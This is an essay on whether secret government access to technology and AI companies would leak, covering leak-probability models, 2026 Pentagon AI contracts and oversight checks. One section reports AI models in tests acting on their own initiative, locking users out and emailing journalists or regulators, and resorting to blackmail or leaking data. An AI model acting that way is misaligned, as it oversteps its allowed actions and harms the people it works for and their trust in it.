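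Leaks can also fail to expose a secret, although Grimes assumed that any leak would. Hagen's best counterexamples involve the NSA. Mark Klein disclosed information about AT&T in 2006, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information. Prosecutors charged Drake. Hagen thinks hardly anyone but conspiracy theorists paid attention until Snowden supplied proof. This overstates the case, since Klein's documents set off a lawsuit and a debate in Congress, but the government never confirmed what Klein said.

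Some of Hagen's other examples are weaker. He cites people who confessed to a part in the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King, but accepts that those confessions may be false. These cases do show that confessions without evidence rarely settle a dispute.

Grimes's estimates partly allow for failed leaks, because he measured the time until the public knew, not the time until somebody first complained. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed problems at the FBI laboratory, had written hundreds of letters to his superiors since 1992. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. A group of Black professionals who opposed the study had also sent an editorial to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, without result. Grimes's *p* therefore combines the chance that someone speaks with the chance that people believe them. Being believed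 depends heavily on proof, which Snowden had and Drake and Binney did not.

Hagen thinks the Tuskegee study alone disproves the claim that large conspiracies quickly fail. The study ran for 40 years, from 1932 to 1972, but Grimes counted only the last 25 because he thought it became unethical once doctors had penicillin to treat the men. Hagen objects that the doctors deceived the men from the start, and that the ethics are irrelevant to how long people kept quiet. He is right about this, but counting all 40 years only lowers the Tuskegee *p* from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million. The study is a poor example for either side because its doctors published their results in medical journals.

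Grimes's own numbers are a bigger problem for his claim that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. At his lowest estimate of *p*, the yearly chance that any one person exposes the secret, 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping it for about 170 years. He also calculated that keeping the chance of exposure to 5% or less would limit a conspiracy to about 2,500 people for five years, 502 for 25 years and 125 for a century. Ross calculates that 100 conspirators would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. That figure isn't a realistic forecast, but it shows how weak the argument is for small groups.

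Keeley argued that even a conspiracy that starts small has to grow, because any investigators who find nothing must have been in on it. Ross answers that a small group can deceive investigators without recruiting them. The law also allows judges of the secret FISA court and members of the intelligence committees in Congress to learn about a secret surveillance programme without becoming conspirators. Secrecy rules bind them as soon as they know. More people then know about the programme, but most of those added face heavy penalties for talking, and some believe it is legal because they approved it.

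Grimes also responded to the argument that compartmentalisation keeps the number of people who know a secret small. In 2021 he wrote that this argument "fails utterly" for medical and scientific conspiracies, because other scientists can test a false claim independently. His reply is strong for vaccines but does not apply to a technology company, because users of an email service cannot test whether the company is copying messages to an agency, and neither can most of its employees.

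Both sides accept, and Hagen says explicitly, that a larger group is more likely to be exposed, other things being equal. They disagree about how often other things are equal, and in cases of government access they probably seldom are. Ross adds that direct evidence can justify believing something that was very unlikely beforehand, as when somebody sees their winning lottery numbers on television. In the same way, it would have been a mistake in 2006 to dismiss Klein's wiring diagrams on the grounds that AT&T had too many employees to keep such a secret.

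### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the people entrusted with the secret. Its most important omission is people like Klein, whom AT&T had not told. In the best-documented American cases, employees outside the secret, such as Yahoo's security team, found the access.

The correct formula can also account for bystanders. Suppose *B* employees work on systems where they might notice the access, each has a chance *d* of noticing it in a given year, and someone who notices has a chance *q* of exposing it. The yearly rate of exposure becomes roughly *Np* + *Bdq*. Nobody has measured *d* or *q*, but invented values show how much they could matter. With 200 such employees, a 1% yearly chance of noticing and a 2% chance of speaking out, bystanders alone would give a 33% chance of exposure over ten years, almost three times the figure for 50 people in the know at Grimes's highest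 *p*.

Secret cooperation may be harder to hide in a larger company, which usually has more engineers who look at logs, review code and investigate faults. But this depends on how many people can see the relevant system, and managers can reduce that number by putting the equipment in a locked room. They can also explain the access to a bystander, who then has a duty of silence too.

Staff turnover makes a secret harder to keep. Suppose a company keeps 50 people on a secret project and replaces 15% of them each year. After ten years, 125 people will know the secret, and 75 of them will have left the project. Together they will have known it for 875 person-years, compared with 500 if nobody had been replaced, which raises the expected number of leaks by 75%. Those who have left the company also no longer risk losing their jobs there. Intelligence agencies prefer employees with long careers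 partly for this reason. Compartmentalised projects at a company may also have lower turnover than the rest of its workforce.

Grimes also assumed that each person decides independently whether to speak, which Ross disputes for two reasons. Someone who has kept a secret for five years will probably keep it for a sixth, so a secret that survives its early years becomes safer than the formula predicts. Senior people can also threaten junior ones, which tends to keep the whole group quiet. Knowing that others could speak may also keep people quiet, as it did in the experiment that added a second insider. If *p* falls as the group grows, doubling the number of people who know the secret will less than double the risk. After a first leak, however, others can become more likely to speak, as happened at Google over Dragonfly.

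The number of separate arrangements matters as much as the size of each one. If 100 companies each had a secret arrangement that 50 people knew about, each arrangement would have an 11.5% chance of exposure over ten years at Grimes's highest *p*. On average, about 11 would come out and 89 would stay hidden. A newspaper reader would see a new scandal nearly every year and might reasonably conclude that such secrets always come out. Keeley's impression that government agencies leak constantly is therefore compatible with Coady's suspicion that many secrets are never exposed.

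Secret arrangements are not always kept separate from one another. The same few lawyers and engineers may handle all of a company's secret demands, so one of them could expose many at once. An insider at an agency that works with dozens of companies could expose even more, as Snowden's disclosures showed.

Company culture is harder to quantify. The figure Swire heard, more than 90%, was one executive's guess about one company, made soon after Snowden's disclosures. Admiring a whistleblower is also much easier than becoming one, and the surveys of ordinary workplaces found that people overestimate how likely they are to report wrongdoing. Managers can weaken the effect of culture by choosing whom to tell. An executive who needs 50 discreet employees out of 100,000 can leave out those who sympathize with whistleblowers.

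Culture should therefore have the most influence on bystanders, whom nobody selected for the secret work. A company whose employees distrust government surveillance may still keep a secret among a few cleared lawyers, but it would be risky to cooperate secretly through a system that hundreds of other engineers maintain. Dragonfly is again the clearest example, since its managers had excluded the privacy staff who did most to stop it.

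Monitoring employees makes secret cooperation easier to hide. *Can Technology Prevent Leaks* (2015), a paper by an American law professor, argues that the authorities should make more use of technology that prevents leaks, as well as threatening leakers with prosecution. Swire expected computing to make secrets harder to keep, but it also lets a company record who opens each file and limit who can copy it. Nobody has good data on which effect is stronger. A security engineer who uses access logs to find a secret feed will usually leave a record of the search in the same logs.

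## Would employees of AI companies expose secret government access?

In 2026, hundreds of employees of AI companies protested against their employers' military work, but almost all of them objected to contracts that were already public or soon would be. There is much less evidence on whether employees would expose a secret arrangement.

### What a government could want from an AI company

A government might want early use of an unreleased model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to run their most capable systems in-house first and perhaps never sell some of them. Outsiders know very little about how companies use such systems. An agency with access to one could, for example, look for flaws in other countries' software before anyone had prepared defences.

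An agency might also run a model on a classified network. These networks are cut off from the public internet, so most of the company's staff could know about the deployment without seeing what officials asked the model to do.

The company could also loosen a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse certain requests. Or the agency might want to read users' conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot company can usually read the messages it stores, so officials can send it the same secret demands they send an email provider. Congress widened the legal definition of a service provider in 2024, and it probably now covers chatbot companies.

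| Kind of access | Company staff who could notice | What the public knew in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased or restricted models | Engineers who run the model and manage accounts | Some governments and NATO have announced access |
| Classified deployments | Mostly staff with clearances | The contracts exist, but the tasks are secret |
| Loosened safeguards | Staff who train the model or set its filters | One disputed contract clause at OpenAI, one reported duty at Google |
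| Users' conversations | A few lawyers and engineers | At most, rough totals of legal demands |

### What is public about government use of AI models

In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. In February 2026 OpenAI added a version of ChatGPT to the department's AI platform, which has 3 million military and civilian users, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to use AI on classified networks.

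OpenAI has also publicised its work with other governments. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists cyber-defence partners from Canada to South Korea and mentions work with Britain on testing models. In a November exercise, NATO staff built and used AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, with OpenAI's help. Tucker (2026) reported that arrangement the same month in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*.

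The most detailed evidence on the American contracts came from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, through which The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes these documents. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The documents included one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. In September the government had still not handed over the equivalent documents for the other companies.

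The public does not know which operations have used the models, what officials ask them, or how often a safeguard blocks a request. The companies may not know either. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor that used its model Claude, about Claude's part in the operation. Anthropic later suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. If its executives had to ask a contractor, its engineers had little chance of finding out on their own.

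### The 2026 dispute over military terms

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from an appeals court's opinion.

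The government responded by calling Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. President Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

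Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August the California court set one designation aside after the judge found it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

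OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. The terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow the military to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the deal still ruled out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scores. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, and some of its engineers and researchers have security clearances to work on the project.

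Leaks and heavy criticism followed, and OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March, The Decoder reported. It forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Barak, 2026), an essay in which OpenAI computer scientist Boaz Barak gives his own opinions, says that OpenAI's leaders promised to tell the public if the company made a new agreement with the NSA. The promise does not appear in OpenAI's published account of the contract or in the national security principles it issued in July, which do not rule out helping with intelligence operations. The leaders might also be unable to keep the promise, because a new agreement with the NSA could itself be classified.

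Some former officials doubted the exclusion from the start. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he had no confidence in the contract's language, adding, "in some parts I don't even believe it". He thought the military would want the tools for intelligence analysis in wartime. Carson co-founded a campaign group that Anthropic partly funds, so he was not a neutral judge. But outsiders cannot check the claim because OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract.

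Google signed a classified agreement in April. According to press reports, it allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions. It also requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but that wording probably does not bind the government.

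### Protests and disclosures

Google's employees protested before and after the deal. In late February about 250 of its AI staff asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to stop any agreement that crossed Anthropic's two red lines. Dean and several colleagues then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as did some researchers at OpenAI. In April more than 600 employees urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work, but Google signed the deal anyway.

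Several people resigned. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security, said that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). In October two researchers left DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to leave (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

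These people risked their careers, but they did not reveal a secret arrangement. An employee can care enough about military AI to resign over it and still keep the employer's confidences. One DeepMind researcher who had organised much of the opposition made a point of never speaking to journalists, even off the record. He learned from a late-night group chat that Google had signed, because the company had not told its staff, and he then resigned.

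Other employees did leak. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo on 26 February about the limits he would seek, and *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* describes it as "widely leaked". The public also learned that he had told employees "You don't get to weigh in on that" about military decisions, according to Blaze Media's *Sam Altman says NSA can't use OpenAI* (2026). Many employees had received the memo or heard the remark, so leaking either was fairly safe, and neither leak shows that someone on a small classified team would talk.

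An older case is better evidence that AI employees can expose an unannounced project. In September 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, without announcing it. Employees outside the project heard about it on an internal mailing list early in 2018 and were angry. The news site Gizmodo reported it that March, and about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. Google's role had stayed hidden for about six months, less than half as long as its censored search engine for China.

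The disputed clause at OpenAI came out by another route, when Biddle (2026) found it among the papers from the same lawsuit and reported it in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. In an updated version of OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had accepted that version.

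OpenAI said the clause came from an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract did not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told the reporters hours later to disregard that. It remains unresolved which account is right, but either way, people at OpenAI had known for seven months that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, and the public learned of it from a government file.

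In December 2026, secret dealings between the NSA and several AI companies became public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's effort to "a secret regulatory regime", and other reports said the NSA had asked companies to pause research into breaking encryption. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*) but did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). VandeHei gathered his information in both Washington and San Francisco, so his sources could have been officials, company staff or both. The agency was trying to restrict the companies' research rather than use their systems, and companies that disliked the request had a motive to disclose it, much as Apple did with the British notice.

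### Why employees might speak, and why they might not

Many people who work at these companies hold strong views about how governments should use AI. In 2018 DeepMind, its founders and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Some researchers chose their employer partly for its stated principles, and they would see a secret deal that broke those principles as a betrayal. Earlier insiders stayed quiet partly because they were unsure whether the access was wrong, and these researchers would not have that doubt.

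Skilled AI researchers can also find new jobs more easily than Mark Klein could have when he worked at AT&T. Rival companies compete for them, and many researchers are rich enough to stop working for a while. This helps those who resign more than those who leak, because rivals would be much less willing to hire a researcher known to have leaked government secrets, particularly now that most of these companies have Pentagon contracts too.

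The AI research community is small. Researchers move between companies, attend the same conferences and keep in touch with former colleagues, so a rumour at one laboratory can soon reach the others. OpenAI's pressure on departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements came out this way in 2024. Rumours about secret government access are less likely to start, however, because people with security clearances learn not to reveal the facts that would prompt them.

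Security clearances are probably the strongest reason to expect employees to stay silent. OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers are the employees best placed to see a breach of its red lines, but they could go to prison for describing one to a journalist. A company can also choose its cleared staff from volunteers, who are likely to approve of the work. Under OpenAI's July principles, the company shares what it learns from its government work with other staff only as far as legal and security obligations allow, and it accepts that it may have a limited view of the most sensitive uses.

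Employees could also lose a lot of money, because much of their pay is in shares they have yet to earn. The companies watch their staff closely, partly because foreign governments want to steal their models. In a paper on its security for government partners, OpenAI promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its systems and models. Such monitoring would catch an engineer copying evidence of an arrangement with the NSA, just as it would catch a Chinese spy.

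Finally, providing secret access may take very few people. To put a model on a government's own servers, a company mainly has to copy the trained model's files and help install them. Government staff can then run it. To loosen the safeguards, a handful of engineers could retrain a copy of the model or switch off a filter, and colleagues might mistake the result for one of the many experimental versions that a laboratory produces. The company does have to keep helping, since the department wants each new version. The appeals court observed that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". But a few engineers could handle the updates too.

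Public contracts may make secret ones harder to notice. When Maven came to light, the fact that Google was working for the Pentagon was itself news. Now everyone at OpenAI and Google knows that their company does classified work, so an employee who comes across a locked project can assume it is part of that work. Some of the people most likely to ask questions have also resigned.

The chance of exposure therefore depends largely on how the access works. If a company copied every user's conversations to an agency, the feed would run through storage, networking and security systems that hundreds of engineers maintain, and one of them might well expose it within a few years. Outside researchers constantly test the public versions of models, so a change that made one behave oddly might well be exposed too. Employees would be much less likely to expose a special version on a classified network,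 because few would know about it and those few would rarely see what officials did with it.

### AI agents in place of officials

People inside government exposed several arrangements that company staff had kept quiet about. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, and Israeli intelligence officers helped reveal what Unit 8200 was storing with Microsoft. Barak's essay describes how AI could replace such people. He wrote that authoritarian governments have always needed a large and obedient bureaucracy to watch their citizens. In East Germany, about one person in a hundred was an informant, on top of the full-time secret police. If AI agents did the work instead, whoever controlled their training or instructions would have a staff that would "not leak, whistleblow, or disobey an illegal order".

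Barak's main example is a government that replaces its tax inspectors with AI agents, then uses them to investigate its leaders' political opponents. He thinks existing models could already do much of an inspector's work. Even a well-behaved agent might not object, because each order would look like an ordinary audit. A human inspector who reads the news may notice that the people on the list are all critics of the president, but an agent that starts afresh with every task cannot see the pattern.

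Barak was writing about government, but the argument applies to companies too. Klein and Yahoo's security team found the access through maintenance and security work, which AI agents increasingly do. An agent that found an unexplained copy of customers' messages would report it to whoever had assigned the task. If a manager replied that the feed was authorised, the matter would probably end there, because no technician would be involved who might go to a lawyer two years later, as Klein did.

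It is uncertain how far this has gone. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would build AI co-workers into its analysts' systems within a couple of years, to help draft judgments and check them against its standards. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) quotes him and describes tools that work beside analysts and do not replace them. But each analyst could then handle more work, and an agency that needed fewer analysts would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

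Some features of AI agents would make abuse easier to expose. Their instructions and actions can leave complete written records, so one remaining official with access to the logs might prove more than Snowden could. An auditor could replay thousands of an AI's tax decisions to look for political bias, which nobody can do with human tax inspectors. Barak argued that AI could expand oversight as well as surveillance, and wanted companies to measure the risk of mass surveillance as carefully as they measure the risk of bioweapons. These safeguards only help if someone outside the chain of command can see the records. The agency's leaders would usually decide who sees them, and could choose to keep no logs.

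How much an agent knows depends partly on its design, since developers can give agents a memory and access to the news. But people deploying agents for a sensitive purpose would have little reason to provide either.

### Models that report wrongdoing

Barak's claim that AI agents will not blow the whistle is not always true of existing models. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and test results, describes tests in which the model had access to a computer's command line, was told to take initiative, and discovered serious wrongdoing by the people it was working for. It often acted without asking, including by locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one case it wrote to the Food and Drug Administration because it believed that a drug company had falsified a clinical trial.

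Anthropic had not intended this behaviour. It said such reporting might be right in principle but could go badly wrong if a model had incomplete or misleading information. It advised customers to be careful with instructions that encouraged boldness.

Later tests supported the warning. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI to test other models, and tested 14 models from several developers with it. Whether a model reported its simulated employer depended heavily on how much freedom its instructions gave it and on whether the company's leaders were involved. Some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. They seem to have responded to situations that resembled a scandal as much as to actual harm.

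Kushal Agrawal and colleagues examined the causes more closely in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Instructions that nudged the model to act morally raised the rate substantially. More complicated tasks lowered it, and so did detailed workflows with more tools, which gave the model other things to do.

An agency could easily set up AI agents that would not report secret access. It would write their instructions itself, and it could give each agent a narrow job with a fixed procedure. It could also disconnect them from outside email, as a classified network does anyway. In most published scenarios a company breaks the law, so the model has an obvious authority to tell. A model that discovered secret surveillance by the authorities themselves would have to judge whether a court had approved it, which many human insiders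 could not do either.

Developers mostly try to prevent models from reporting misconduct on their own. In the constitution for Claude published in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be justified in principle. But it tells Claude to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as essentially ruled out for now, because the model's judgment is not good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may raise concerns with the people it works for or decline to continue. In its July principles, OpenAI emphasises the role of people, calling for officials with the authority to oversee high-risk uses, helped where necessary by audit logs and AI tools that detect misuse.

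Anthropic's constitution also contains a partial answer to Barak. Illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, and the company worries that AI could make those people unnecessary. It wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as some of those people would have done. But the constitution covers the general versions of Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that it also has specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution, and a customer with secret work is more likely to want one of those.

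Governments have their own reasons to prevent AI agents from making unauthorised reports. Graves treats an AI agent inside an intelligence agency as a possible insider threat, like a human spy. She cites Anthropic's tests of 16 models from several developers, in which most sometimes resorted to blackmail and some leaked confidential information. She wants agencies to employ officers who would check which data each agent had accessed and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. Such an officer would probably class an unauthorised report to Congress as a malfunction. Researchers can now partly translate a model's internal activity into words, so an agency might detect that a model was considering a report before it sent one, which was not possible with Snowden.

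In the September ruling against Anthropic, the judges decided that a company can create a supply chain risk by shaping what its model will refuse to do, even with "noble intentions". By that reasoning, the department would have a much better reason to exclude a developer that trained its model to report a government customer than it had to exclude Anthropic. Developers are therefore unlikely to go further than training their models to refuse, and if a model refuses an order on a classified network, only the officials who run the network will know.

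## Which other checks work when employees stay silent?

If no employee speaks, management can fight a government demand, outsiders can find evidence of it, or engineers can design the product so that there is little to hand over. Each has worked at least once, though some successes may have started with an insider's tip.

### Yahoo's secret court case

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let officials direct companies to help with surveillance of people believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. Yahoo refused to obey the directives it received, arguing that they violated its customers' Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. In November the government asked the FISA court to force Yahoo to comply.

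According to the government's summary, ODNI's *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence*, the court ruled against Yahoo on 25 April 2008. Yahoo appealed and asked to delay complying until the appeal was over, but on 9 May the court refused, and the government moved to have the company held in contempt. Yahoo then began to comply, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. In August the appeal judges upheld the directives but accepted that Yahoo could rely on its customers' rights, which mattered because the customers did not know there was anything to challenge.

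The government showed several of its briefs only to the judges, so Yahoo's lawyers had to answer arguments they could not fully see. After winning, officials got the court's permission to show documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Yahoo's failed challenge therefore probably made other companies less likely to resist, and Yahoo itself did not contest the 2015 order to scan its customers' email.

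For five years, Yahoo's customers could not know that the company had challenged the government's demands for user data in court. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, Yahoo asked the court to publish the records, and the government agreed that the company's identity no longer needed to be secret. Yahoo released more than 1,500 pages in September 2014 and further documents in May 2016.

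### Companies as stand-ins for the public

Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, argues that companies like Yahoo can act on behalf of a public that cannot see government secrets. Scholars usually give that role to congressional committees, courts, and leakers and whistleblowers, but Deeks finds all of them weak. Committees often lack the incentive or experience to challenge the agencies, judges defer to claims of national security, and leakers appear only occasionally and usually break the law. She adds technology companies, states and cities, and foreign allies. A company understands its own systems, provides help the government needs, and can object in private without exposing any secret.

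The dispute over Apple's encrypted backups fits Deeks's view that allies, as well as companies, can restrain a government, since American officials did more than Apple's lawyers to make Britain retreat. But Deeks acknowledges that companies can restrain the government only while it needs them. The NSA did not need Google's cooperation to tap the links between its data centres, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its terms. Deeks was also writing mainly about cyberattacks, election interference and terrorism, where companies and the government face a common enemy. A company has less reason to question officials when the targets are its own customers and the government pays for its help.

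*Cooperation or Resistance?*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that companies also profit from cooperating. Western Union handed over telegrams under SHAMROCK for 30 years, and it began helping the government informally again after the September 2001 attacks. Resistance can also be good business. In January 2006 Google refused a Justice Department subpoena for millions of users' search queries, while Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar ones. Days later Google launched its censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it had fought the subpoena to make up for the censorship.

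Microsoft had a commercial advantage when it refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. It keeps each customer's data near the customer, so it could easily follow a rule that American warrants don't cover data stored abroad. Google and Facebook move data around the world and would have struggled to follow the same rule.

If reputation drives much of companies' resistance to government demands, they should resist least under a gag order, when customers cannot reward them for fighting. Yahoo fought a secret directive anyway, so reputation can't be the whole explanation. But the public doesn't know how many companies received similar directives and complied.

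### Transparency reports and warrant canaries

Many companies publish transparency reports with counts of the government demands they receive. Google published its first in 2010. In the first half of 2017, Facebook reported 32,716 requests from American law enforcement, covering 52,280 accounts. It supplied at least some data in response to about 80% of the requests. Readers can use such figures to spot a surge in demands, or a government that makes far more of them than its neighbours.

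Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, companies can publish the number of national security demands they receive only in ranges. A company can report different kinds of order separately, in bands of 500 or 1,000 every six months, or combine them into one total, in bands of 250 every six months or 100 once a year. A company that uses the narrower bands therefore reveals less about what the government asked for. The lowest band always includes zero, so a company with 499 orders can publish the same figure as a company with none. In the more detailed formats, a company must also leave out the first order for a new product for 540 days, which hides new kinds of access when the public would most want to know about them.

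Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish the exact number of national security demands it received. It lost on appeal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. Even exact numbers would have left out much of the access in earlier cases. A single order can cover every customer, as the one for Yahoo's scanner did, and when a company sells its services to an agency, there is no demand to count.

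A warrant canary is a company's published statement that it has never received a certain kind of secret order. If an order arrives, the company removes the statement or stops updating it, and attentive readers may infer that it received one. Canaries rely on the legal theory that the government can order a company to keep quiet but cannot force it to lie. No American court has settled whether that theory protects a canary.

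Riseup, a small American email provider used by political activists, failed to renew its warrant canary in the autumn of 2016, and its users feared mass surveillance. In February 2017 Riseup explained that the FBI had served it with two sealed warrants, both for accounts that criminals had used for extortion. The lapse had correctly signaled a secret order, but readers could not tell from it whether the government wanted two accounts or all of them. Riseup replaced the canary with a narrower statement.

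Apple's canary was harder to interpret. In November 2013 the company wrote that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the NSA was using to collect phone records in bulk. The sentence was missing from its reports the following year. Apple may have received an order, or it may have changed its wording because the government had since issued new reporting rules. Canaries are also of little use to the largest companies, which routinely receive secret orders. Once a company has removed the statement, it can't use it to warn users about the next order, which could be much broader.

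### Records requests, lawsuits and legislators

Public-records requests exposed Hemisphere, and a records lawsuit uncovered the Pentagon's request for an AI model that rarely refused. Police forces and contracting officials held those records. Intelligence agencies are much better at withholding theirs. In February 2010, the press reported that Google had turned to the NSA for help after Chinese hackers broke into the company. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested records of the relationship. The NSA refused to say whether it had any, and in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not have to.

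Customers who sue over surveillance often run into the state secrets privilege, as they did in the AT&T cases. Criminal defendants have a better chance of uncovering surveillance because prosecutors must disclose evidence to them. Daniel Rigmaiden, whom the FBI arrested for tax fraud in 2008, represented himself and read thousands of pages of case documents in jail. He worked out that agents had found him with a device that imitates a mobile phone mast, and argued that Verizon had secretly reprogrammed his wireless modem to connect to the device. His research gave defence lawyers and journalists one of their first detailed accounts of the technique. But this check depends on a prosecution, and most people under intelligence surveillance never face a trial.

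Legislators can ask questions that companies feel obliged to answer. In the spring of 2022, Senator Ron Wyden's office received a tip that foreign governments were demanding push notification records from Apple and Google. Push notifications are the alerts that apps send to phones, and almost all of them pass through one of those two companies. The companies' records can show which app sent an alert, when, and to which phone and account, and sometimes contain its text. Apple or Google can therefore have records about people even when they use an encrypted messaging app.

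When Wyden's staff asked the companies about the practice, the companies replied that the US government restricted what they could say. On 6 December 2023 Wyden described the practice in a public letter to the Attorney General and asked him to let the companies discuss it. Apple said it would include these requests in its transparency reports now that the method was public. Within days it also began requiring a judge's approval before handing over the records, as Google already did. Google said its published totals had always included such requests, but readers could not have known this from the totals.

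The single letter brought a quick result, though it came about 20 months after the tip. Nobody has publicly identified the source. If the source was a company employee, the case counts as an insider disclosure, and it shows how little proof an insider needs when a senator can make the inquiries. Wyden could publish the answer because his staff had learned of the practice outside classified briefings. When he learns something in those briefings, as with the FISA court's ruling of March 2026, he can only hint at it and press for declassification.

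### Software that outsiders can test

Security researchers can check some of a company's claims without asking anyone who works there. In April 2020, when Zoom was advertising end-to-end encryption for its video calls, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab examined the app and found that Zoom's servers, not the users' devices, generated the keys. In test calls between people in North America, the key sometimes travelled through a server in Beijing, where the authorities could have demanded it, though nobody showed that they had. Zoom admitted that its encryption did not match the usual definition of end-to-end and changed its routing within days.

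Some software makers help outsiders check their apps. Signal publishes the source code of its messaging app, so an expert can read it, build the app from it and compare the result with the version in the app store. If the two match, the app contains nothing that is missing from the published code. A build that can be checked this way is called verifiable or reproducible.

Even an app with no backdoor can expose messages if it encrypts them with the wrong key. A messaging company could give the sender a key that belongs to an eavesdropper, who would read each message, re-encrypt it with the correct key and pass it on. Users can detect this by comparing security codes, but few do. WhatsApp and Messenger, both owned by Meta, therefore record users' keys in a directory that outsiders can audit. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) explains that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure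 company, checks the directory and keeps a public log of new entries. This means Meta would risk leaving a record if it secretly swapped a key.

A company could also send a doctored app to a single target. To make this harder, Google now records its official Android apps released after 1 May 2026 in a public ledger, and it lists insider attacks among the threats it wants to catch. A doctored app would either be missing from the ledger or be listed where anyone could see it. But the ledger shows only that Google meant to release an app, so researchers still have to work out what the app does.

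### Can Meta read WhatsApp messages?

WhatsApp tells its roughly three billion users that not even WhatsApp can read their personal messages. In 2026 several lawsuits claimed that this was false. The lawsuits concern access by Meta's own staff, but governments could demand any messages that Meta could read.

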